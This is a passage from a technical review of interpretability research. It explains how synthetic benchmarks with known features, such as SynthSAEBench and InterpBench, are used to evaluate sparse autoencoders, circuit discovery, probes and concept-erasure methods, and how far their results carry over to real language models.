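The generator records which features fire, so researchers can score each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings during which the feature is active, and *recall* is the share of the feature's firings during which the latent also fires. If a feature is active in 100 vectors and its latent fires in 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 90/120 = 75% and recall is 90/100 = 90%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

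The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the total cosine similarity, and MCC is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Random directions would score about 0.15 on the standard model because there are so many features to pair each latent with.

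*Uniqueness* is the number of distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It is needed because an SAE whose latents were all perfect copies of one feature would still have an F1 of 1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs trained on real language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training on 200 million vectors takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active in each vector.

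### How the designs compare

The benchmark's website lists these averages over five training runs at an L0 of 25:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 79.2% |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 76.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 83.5% |

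Choosing a design by reconstruction alone would lead to matching pursuit, which has the best reconstruction but the worst F1. The design with the best F1 is next to last in reconstruction.

Matryoshka's lead shrinks when the SAEs fire only 20 latents per vector. JumpReLU's F1 rises to 0.824 and BatchTopK's to 0.818, while Matryoshka's falls to 0.860. The benchmark's makers attribute the two improvements to absorption. An SAE that has merged parents with children needs fewer latents per vector, so if it has to fire 25, the extra firings are likely to be wrong. Across all designs, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

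Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed a new auxiliary term for the Matryoshka SAE, which reduced its number of dead latents and improved its scores, especially at low L0. They also tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data.

No SAE came close to matching ordinary logistic probes, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. These features' firings can therefore be read almost perfectly with linear weights, despite superposition. Probes have the advantage of labels, which let them learn weights that cancel interference from other features, as in the filters of Haufe and colleagues.

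Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs themselves are at fault, since the data contain exactly the kind of features that SAEs assume. But the recommended width accounts for part of the shortfall in MCC. Suppose a parent feature has a latent but its four children do not, and each child is active a quarter of the time the parent is. If all the features have equal strength and orthogonal directions, the parent latent minimizes squared error by pointing along the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's, which gives it a cosine of only 0.89 with the parent's true direction. Even a well-trained SAE this narrow can therefore lower its loss by moving away from the true directions.

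### Better reconstruction without the features

A matching pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time instead of using an encoder. It finds the latent that best matches the input vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. Each new latent can therefore correct errors left by earlier ones. An ordinary encoder cannot do this because it computes all the coefficients from the input vector at once.

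Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features and holding every SAE at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching pursuit then explained more of the variance, even as its F1 and MCC fell, while the other designs explained less. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits superposition noise, using the accidental overlap between directions to rebuild vectors from the wrong features.

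We can calculate the accidental overlap between a random vector and 4,096 unrelated random directions. Subtracting the best match removes about 1% of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 2% in 768 and nearly 6% in 256. Twenty-five such steps can rebuild a substantial part of the vector without any correct features.

### What changing the generator showed

With deeper trees (six levels, two children per feature), Matryoshka still had the best F1 and MCC, and matching pursuit still had the best reconstruction. Varying each feature's strength more lowered F1 for every design, because weak firings are hard to distinguish from superposition noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot explain why the standard L1 design had the best MCC at the most variable settings.

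Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these effects less dramatic than those of superposition, but their test could not produce strong correlations. They raised the scale of the entries of *F* from 0 to 0.25, but the generator shrinks all of *F* whenever the diagonal δ would fall below 0.01 for any feature. By calculation, this happens at a scale of about 0.13 when *F* has 25 columns, so the typical correlation never rises above about 0.08. A benchmark for studying correlated features would need a smaller set of strongly correlated features or a different way of constructing Σ.

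The benchmark's speed also makes it easy to optimize against. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the benchmark's makers describe having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do this optimization. They caution that they had not yet verified how well the resulting improvements transfer to language models.

### A second test with a different winner

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler generator with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity match the data.

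When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

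When the features' frequencies varied widely, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. A design can explain most of the variance while recovering a minority of the features because common features account for most firings. Under the published distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%.

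Korznikov and colleagues consider their test more demanding than earlier ones because it has 32 times as many features as dimensions, a ratio common in real SAEs. But interference depends mainly on the number of dimensions, and their test has only 100. Superposition noise in their data is roughly half as large as a typical feature, compared with about a fifth in the standard model of *SynthSAEBench*. Part of the failure may therefore come from features overlapping more than they would in larger spaces.

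They also ran the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench* and got a different ranking from the benchmark's original comparison, which did not include TopK. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.825 for TopK, 0.499 for JumpReLU, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, which had ranked first in the original comparison.

The two sets of results are hard to compare. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery formula averages over all true features, while MCC averages only over matched pairs. With 3,200 latents, the width in their own test, an SAE could score at most about 0.44 on 16,384 features, because each latent would have to represent about five of them. The 0.825 must therefore come from a wider SAE or a different average. Their Matryoshka SAE may also have lacked the auxiliary term. At the least, the ranking of designs depends on training details as well as the data.

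### Testing the benchmarks themselves

With known features, researchers can also test the indirect scores they use on language models. The main collection of these scores is *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of whether three of these scores are higher for SAEs known to be better.

He trained 35 SAEs on the standard synthetic model, using the five designs above at seven levels of L0. He added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, whose latents are the 4,096 most common features and fire exactly when they should. He then built artificial versions of the three scores:

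- *Sparse probing* trains a probe on only a few latents, and its accuracy is the score. Chanin made 92 tasks of this kind. Some ask whether a single feature is active, and others ask about combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Combinations stand in for human concepts that a model stores as several features.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) is the score for side effects described in the opening section. Here the related concepts are sibling features, in 60 groups of four.
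- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted one. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores on balanced data. Chanin used 9 to 12 pairs of concepts per run.

Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. He calls these features covered ("in-sae") and the other 12,288 uncovered. Tasks on uncovered features serve as a control, because scores on these tasks should not depend on how well the SAE learned the covered features.

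The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

| Score | Features in the task | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | Single, covered | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | Combinations, covered | 0.87 | 0.51 |
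| Sparse probing, 16 latents | Combinations, mixed | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | Single, uncovered | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP, 10 latents | Covered | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 10 latents | Uncovered | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Covered | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | Covered | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing performed best, despite a weak result on single covered features. That result is partly a ceiling effect, since almost every trained SAE scored above 99% on these features while the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Combinations of features are harder and separate the SAEs better.

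TPP was unrelated to MCC on the features it should measure and tracked MCC more closely on those it should ignore. SCR seemed acceptable with 10 latents, but it still ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, it gave worse SAEs higher scores. The unwanted concept in these tasks consists of only one or two features, so switching off 500 latents also removes many unrelated features. This may lower the score of an SAE that separates features well more than the score of one that mixes them.

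Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the generator. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 when feature strengths varied more to −0.10 when features fired more often. He considers this difference too large to be chance, although each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a random ranking of five items gives a correlation of 0.90 or higher about 4% of the time. The control for sparse probing also weakened in two variants, where the correlation on single uncovered features rose to about 0.7, probably because the probe could detect those features through related latents.

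The other scores in the audit need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could test them only for consistency. The most reliable was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of 5. When he repeated the evaluation of one SAE with new random seeds, its score varied by 0.2% on sae-probes, 4% on SCR and 39% on TPP at 10 latents. Even sae-probes did poorly at distinguishing four variants of the Matryoshka design. Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR.

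Yet the two rejected scores, TPP and SCR, detect a fault that sparse probing cannot. Chanin took an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent still fired at the right times but wrote the wrong direction. Editing a representation with this SAE would change the wrong concept. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. RAVEL, an interchange-style benchmark that tests whether latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing only moved from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes stayed at 0.881, because both use only the encoder. Sparse probing tracks MCC, a measure of decoder directions, only because ordinary training keeps the encoder and decoder matched.

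## Networks trained to contain a known mechanism

Sampled vectors come with no known computation, so to test how an edit affects behaviour, researchers can choose a mechanism and then train a network to follow it.

Researchers have mostly used transformers, the networks behind language models, when training networks to contain a known mechanism. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Both types of layer add their results to the residual stream, the vector that each position carries from layer to layer.

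### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language designed around what transformers can do. An operation on single positions becomes a feed-forward layer, and an operation that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. One of their examples computes the share of x's so far:

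```
is_x       = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
frac_prevs = average of is_x over this and all earlier positions
```

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block, assigns the blocks to layers, reserves separate axes of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weights. The compiled example has 14 entries per position, of which twelve hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the output.

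This small network is useful for testing probes and edits. After the first feed-forward layer, it stores the presence of an x twice, in the entry for the token and in is_x. The two entries are always equal, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight, and its direction is at least 45 degrees from the is_x axis. But only is_x affects the output after this layer, so erasing the token entry doesn't change the output. Erasing is_x makes every output 0, even though a new probe could still detect every x from the token entry.

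Editing one position also affects the outputs at other positions. For example, setting is_x to 1 at the second position changes the outputs to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. A benchmark of separate vectors cannot test for effects across positions.

Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that these networks have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues had tried to add superposition by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. Each row of this matrix is the direction of one variable, so the directions are known even though they overlap. The compression removed unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition. However, Gupta and colleagues note that any component that was entirely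 zero remains zero after compression.

### Training a network to follow a program

*Interchange intervention training* (IIT) starts from a network with random or pretrained weights. The researcher decides which part of the network should hold which variable of a program. During training, they replace that part's activations on one input with its activations on another, make the same replacement in the program, and adjust the weights so that the network's output matches the program's.

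Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, *a* and *b*, are 1:

```
unit 1 = 0.45a + 0.05b
unit 2 = 0.05a + 0.5b
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1        positive means "true"
```

The network is right for all four inputs. But suppose unit 1 is meant to hold *a* and unit 2 to hold *b*. Copying unit 1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should give "true", but the score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raised the IIA to 100%.

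After that step, unit 1 is about 0.50*a* + 0.05*b*. It still has a different value for each of the four inputs, so a nonlinear probe could read *b* from it perfectly. The training controls how a unit affects the output, but the unit can still contain other information, so a probe that finds a second concept there is not wrong.

IIT also never swaps the parts of the network that have no role in the program, so these parts can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2 and does so by adding three parts, with values 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. If only the first part has an assigned role, every swap in training gives the right answer, but swapping the second part alone would change the output.

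Gupta and colleagues' *strict* version adds a third term to the loss:

```
loss = error on ordinary inputs
     + error after swapping a part with a role
     + error after swapping a part without one
```

The last term treats the answer for the original input as correct, so it penalizes the network whenever a part without a role influences the output.

### Building and checking InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Eighty-five follow compiled RASP programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords. The last follows a simplified version of a mechanism that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 Small chooses between the names in the Mary and John sentences. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so some heads have no role.

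The main evaluation used 16 of the program-based networks, which Gupta and colleagues trained until every swap in the validation data gave the intended answer. They then swapped one part at a time and counted how often the answer changed. Swapping a part without a role changed at most 9% of answers, and in most of the networks practically none. Networks trained without the strict term had several such parts with much larger effects.

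The check also reveals a flaw in one answer key. For the network that returns its input unchanged, the key assigns a role to a part that has no measurable effect, so a method that leaves this part out would score lower.

Other kinds of edit gave less reassuring results. In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, setting a part without a role to zero changed a median of 75% of answers. The strict term allows this because such a part can still add a constant that later layers rely on, and zeroing removes that constant while a swap leaves it in place.

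Gupta and colleagues also set all the parts without a role to their average activations at the same time. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%, with a median of 90%. It fell to zero for the network that computes the share of x's, where an answer counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more. About 71% of that network's answers moved by more than 0.1, a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

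They suggest that replacing so many parts pushes the activations outside their natural range. Small errors that are harmless one at a time may also add up. Either way, training had swapped only one such part at a time, so the network was not trained to withstand changes to many at once. For the 69 networks they added later, they swapped a random half of these parts together.

Strict training made the weights look more natural. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the distribution of weights in one layer of the strictly trained and compiled networks differed from that of an ordinarily trained network, where 0 means identical. The strictly trained network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87.

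### Testing circuit discovery

Researchers have mainly used these networks to test *circuit discovery*, the search for the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement hardly changes the result.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all connections at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several intermediate points.
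- Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. An edgewise variant does this for connections.

Each method was scored by its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one. In 2024, ACDC did best. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time and a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score 74% of the time. Its lead over edgewise subnetwork probing was statistically significant but tiny (54%), and its lead over EAP-IG was not significant.

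EAP's poor result may be partly due to how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. A method that relies on gradients at a single point would do worse on such networks even if it worked well on ordinary ones.

Two studies from 2026 report different results. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how many connections each method got wrong on the 16 main networks and the Mary and John network. EAP-IG averaged 2.98 errors and EAP averaged 3.61. Their own method, which uses regression to predict later activations from earlier ones without interventions, averaged 3.16 and took a third of EAP-IG's time. For all three methods, 72% to 81% of the errors were missed connections.

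Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five older methods on 16 networks. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold.

They also trained a model on networks with known circuits to predict the circuits in other networks. Its median AUROC was 0.946, but this score can mislead because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of all connections. When the predicted circuit could be no larger than the true one, the model found a median of only 46% of the true connections.

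During their preparations, Tan and colleagues also found that one of the 84 networks they considered was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. The circuits probably repeat because many programs, such as those that double or square each number, need only a single feed-forward layer. An average over the whole collection would therefore count a few simple circuits many times. Making more networks is also hard. When Tan and colleagues applied strict training to 30 further programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

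### Several mechanisms in one network

Each InterpBench network performs one task and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test SAEs. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to make a more suitable test by training several mechanisms into one transformer.

The network performs four hand-designed tasks. Two check strings of brackets, one for whether the brackets are balanced so far and the other for whether there are more opening than closing ones. Of the other two, one removes letters that repeat the previous letter, and the other removes letters that have appeared anywhere before. An extra token at the start of each input specifies which task to perform, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The tasks share feed-forward layers but use separate attention heads.

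When a swap changes the task token from "letters" to "brackets", the rest of the input still consists of letters, for which the bracket program has no answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced those letters with random brackets before running the program, so the answer key for swaps between tasks is partly an arbitrary convention.

They released the trained networks and a procedure for combining further tasks. They also improved strict training by introducing swaps of random groups of parts, which are meant to stop spare parts from backing each other up. Gupta and colleagues adopted this method for the later InterpBench networks.

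The design was meant to make single neurons in the shared layers serve several tasks, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not check whether this happened, and they trained no SAEs on those layers. Superposition would probably require many more tasks or a much narrower network. They also point out that if an SAE failed to find the expected features, the cause could be either the SAE or the strict training.

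### Testing probes and edits

InterpBench is also poorly suited to testing methods that look for directions. Its answer key lists the attention head or feed-forward layer that carries a variable, but not the variable's direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning variables to subspaces instead, which would allow tests of DAS as well as SAEs.

These networks offer a reference for edits even when the directions are not known. Swapping a whole component that has a role in the program is known to produce the program's answer in nearly every case. A researcher could make the same change along one learned direction and compare its effects on all later layers with those of the full swap. This comparison would reveal edits that give the right answer but activate different units than the full swap does.

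Few researchers have yet tested edits on planted mechanisms. Liu and Chen did so in the experiment described earlier, where DAS often relied on dormant pathways they had planted in GPT-2 Small. Another example is *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which tests a method for classifying how a network passes variables from the parts that compute them to the parts that use them. The test networks had shared, local, mixed or distributed routes, and the method was not given these labels. Of the 12 networks without a shared route, it wrongly classified one as shared. It also misclassified a local route as mixed.

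Researchers have also tested SAEs on networks trained to play chess and Othello. The rules of these games define the board features, but nobody planted a mechanism in the networks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found little difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four other designs in this test, except that Matryoshka did somewhat worse when many latents fired. But on *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka had a clear lead in F1. The board-game test measures how well latents match features that people defined, though the network may store those features in some other form.

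### Sampled vectors and planted mechanisms compared

The table compares three ways of providing a known answer.

| | Sampled vectors | Compiled network | Strictly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each concept | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Distribution of the vectors | Known | Follows from the inputs | Unknown |
| Weights | None | Set by the compiler | Learned |
| Effect of an edit on later layers | None | Exactly computable | Known for swaps of whole parts |
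| Unintended mechanisms | None | None | Possible |

The second row matters for the questions about correlation in earlier sections. With sampled vectors, a researcher can set the noise correlation within a class to 0.2 or 0.9 and leave everything else unchanged. In a trained network, they can control correlations between the inputs, but training determines how these appear in the representation, so they have to estimate the within-class covariance from samples, as in any ordinary network.

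In return, the strictly trained network has attention, several layers and weights produced by training. Its mechanism may also be reasonably natural for simple tasks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers that had learned algorithmic tasks without any planted mechanism. They could often reduce a transformer to a simple RASP program when it also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data.

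## Which findings carry over to real networks

A result on synthetic data shows how a method behaves on data from one generator. To apply that result to a language model, researchers must assume that the model and the generator have certain properties in common, and which properties those are depends on whether the method failed or succeeded.

### Counterexamples, failures and successes

A single counterexample, even an artificial one, refutes a claim that a method always works. For instance, Kumar, Tan and Sharma's padded sentences refute the claim behind amnesic probing that a drop in accuracy after erasing a concept always means the network relied on it.

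A method without a guarantee can still be useful. Klein proved that a probe can rank a concept perfectly on the examples where concept and nuisance differ and still respond to the nuisance. Klein then used the quality of this ranking to choose among 70 probes of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. In the probes' training data, concept and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. On restaurant reviews, the usual choice, the probe with the highest AUROC, had a CF_N of 0.69, meaning that flipping the nuisance moved its score by 69% of the gap between the classes. The probe chosen by Klein's measure had a CF_N of 0.54. On short biographies, CF_N fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The average drop in AUROC was at most 0.012.

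A method's failure on a synthetic benchmark predicts failure on a real network only if the cause is present in both. Researchers have to find the cause by changing one setting of the benchmark's generator at a time, then check whether it is also present in the real network. Success on the benchmark shows that the method can work when the generator's assumptions hold. If the method later fails on a real network, that success also rules out some explanations, such as a bug in the code.

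### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design has little chance of working on a real language model if it fails on data with exactly the structure it was designed for.

The argument assumes that the synthetic data are at least as easy as real data in every respect that matters to the method. Giving each concept a fixed linear direction does not ensure this. For example, independent component analysis (ICA) searches without labels for directions along which the data look least like a bell curve. It would fail on the 20-entry Gaussian vectors used to test concept erasure, even with uncorrelated features, because those data have the same bell-shaped distribution along every direction. On the ten-class grid, where the concepts also have fixed directions, ICA could find the two-valued feature *g*₁, which PCA cannot distinguish from the noise dimensions without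 a huge sample. A real network may well have the non-Gaussian structure that ICA needs and the Gaussian vectors lack.

This objection applies less to the SAEs in the benchmark, which rely on sparsity that the generator provides. They also process one vector at a time, so they could not use word order. A new design that used neighbouring words would be at a disadvantage, because the generator draws every vector independently.

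Real data could also be easier because their features overlap less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to match the benchmark's overlap, an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.15. In a space of 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would have an average below 0.1. The interference in reading one feature also depends on how many others are active. By calculation, a 6,000-dimensional model would need about 270 active features per vector to produce the same interference as the benchmark does with 34, but nobody knows how many are active in real models.

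Making feature strengths more variable lowered every SAE design's F1 but brought its latents closer to the true directions. Directions could therefore be easier to recover in a language model whose features vary more in strength than the benchmark's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how to set the number of features, their correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap realistically, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

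Failure on the standard model is a good reason to distrust an SAE design, but the design may still work on some language models. A design that fails on linear features could make further errors in real networks because of nonlinear features.

### Known results that the benchmark reproduces

As evidence that their benchmark is realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results that researchers had already found with SAEs trained on language models:

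- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests.
- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than logistic probes do.
- Letting more latents fire raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

The paper concludes that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. The agreement is encouraging, especially on the first two results, where the benchmark separates reconstruction from latent quality, as tests on language models do.

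However, all five results were known beforehand, and some depend on training choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU to do better on the synthetic data, which makes its near-tie with BatchTopK less informative. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the designs differently on the same benchmark, with Matryoshka last of four. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction from the benchmark before checking it on language models. One candidate is the finding that matching pursuit reconstructs better as features overlap more, although it recovers them less well.

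### Concept erasure on images and text

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* tests the concept-erasure methods from the earlier comparison on three real data sets, using the last layer of trained networks. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognize the type of bird in a photograph, and the unwanted concept is the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in a photograph of a person, and the unwanted concept is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, a BERT model judges whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted concept is a "!!" at the end of the second sentence.

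The task label and the unwanted label agreed in up to 90% of the training examples but were uncorrelated in the test data. At 90% agreement on MultiNLI, average accuracy was 79.9% with JSE, 79.8% with LEACE, 78.3% with RLACE and 74.3% with no edit. JSE no longer had the clear lead it had on the synthetic vectors and the photographs.

Accuracy is more informative when broken down by group, so the table shows one average for the two groups in which the labels agree and another for the two in which they differ. The first row uses a feature correlation of 0.9, and the others use 90% label agreement.

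| Data | JSE, labels agree | JSE, labels differ | LEACE, labels agree | LEACE, labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vectors | 83.8% | 82.1% | 52.8% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.6% | 69.8% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 91.6% | 78.1% | 61.4% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 91.1% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 91.0% |

On MultiNLI, the two methods have nearly the same average accuracy for opposite reasons. After JSE, the classifier does much better when the labels agree, as it would if it still relied on the punctuation. After LEACE, it does much better when they differ. LEACE produced the same pattern on the synthetic vectors by subtracting part of the main feature.

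LEACE's failure appears on all three real data sets, while JSE's success carries over fully only to Waterbirds. The synthetic analysis helps explain the difference. LEACE's failure requires only a correlation between the two features, which the experimenters created in all the data sets. JSE's success also requires the concepts to have directions at right angles. The JSE paper suggests that fine-tuning may have made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation.

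A second experiment on MultiNLI fits this explanation. The experimenters fine-tuned BERT only on sentence pairs without "!!", so nothing in fine-tuning linked the marks to the task. They then fitted each erasure method on data with and without the marks. Only JSE caused no loss of accuracy, and the other methods reduced accuracy more as the correlation increased. The test shows that JSE preserved the task features, but it provides little evidence of whether JSE removed the punctuation feature, since an edit that changed nothing would also pass.

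### The same probes on synthetic vectors and real text

Klein ran the same probe-training code on synthetic vectors and on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein could not flip a nuisance in the language models by adding a known vector, and edited the text instead. For example, an edit to a restaurant review changes the opinion of the food but not of the service.

The table gives the range of CF_N among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, with a margin of 0.01. The concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples.

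| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person, such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The main finding of the synthetic test, that equally accurate probes can differ several-fold in how strongly they respond to a nuisance, carries over to real networks. Correlated training data also matters there. When the training labels were unrelated, the net effect of the nuisance on the most accurate probes mostly disappeared, except on the restaurant reviews.

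Of the two nuisances in product reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews, while first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative ones. Yet when Klein made both equally correlated with the concept in the training data, probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation. As in the synthetic test, the reliance came from the probe's training data, not from the nuisance's natural association with the concept.

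The size of the effect does not carry over. On the synthetic vectors, 90% agreement gave every standard probe a CF_N of about 0.75, but the values in the table range from 0.02 to 0.83. For negation, a forecast of 0.75 would be too high by a factor of more than six.

Overlapping directions show why the size of an effect can change. On the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83. When the training labels are unrelated, the earlier calculation predicts that a difference-of-averages probe has a CF_N equal to this cosine. Klein found that predictions of CF_N based on the measured geometry had an average error of 0.11. For logistic probes, CF_N was nearly as large as the overlap on the synthetic vectors but much smaller than the overlap on the reviews. The most accurate probes of Qwen2.5-7B had a CF_N of only 0.02 to 0.28.

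The earlier formula for least-squares probes accounts for much of this difference. With an overlap of 0.74 and a noise variance of 1, it gives a CF_N of 0.66, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. Lowering the noise variance to 0.07 reduces CF_N to 0.28 and raises the AUROC to about 0.98. The opinion of service was much easier to decode than the concept in Klein's synthetic setting, and Klein does not present that setting as a model of the real representations.

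Real edits add uncertainty that the synthetic test avoids. Klein started with 210 human-written edits to the restaurant reviews and kept the 86 that two language models judged to change the food opinion and nothing else of importance. After this filtering, the CF_N values of the most accurate probes of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.61–1.15 to 0.46–0.89. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the absolute values.

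### Divergence in larger models

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested adding the difference between two averages, replacing a representation with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace with DAS. In each case, the edited vectors were further from natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other. Divergence therefore also occurs outside the ten-class grid, although this does not show that the edits led to wrong conclusions.

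They also added the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls edited vectors towards natural ones, to an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on this loss, divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same.

This matches the synthetic experiment only partly, because in the language model Grant and colleagues compared whole vectors and continued to train on the outputs. They reported better transfer to new classes only for the grid, and they caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that an edit avoids activating unused pathways.

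The method requires natural vectors with the right combination of values, which are easy to get from a generator. The language-model task used continuous values, so matching examples were rare in the data set, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable input for each swap. This would be much harder for a concept such as sarcasm, because no simple rule can set it to a chosen value.

### Do concepts have fixed directions?

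Most of the generators give each concept a fixed direction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which networks appear to store some concepts in other forms. Letting DAS learn a nonlinear map instead of a matrix could accommodate these forms, but the paper shows that this can also make a successful swap meaningless.

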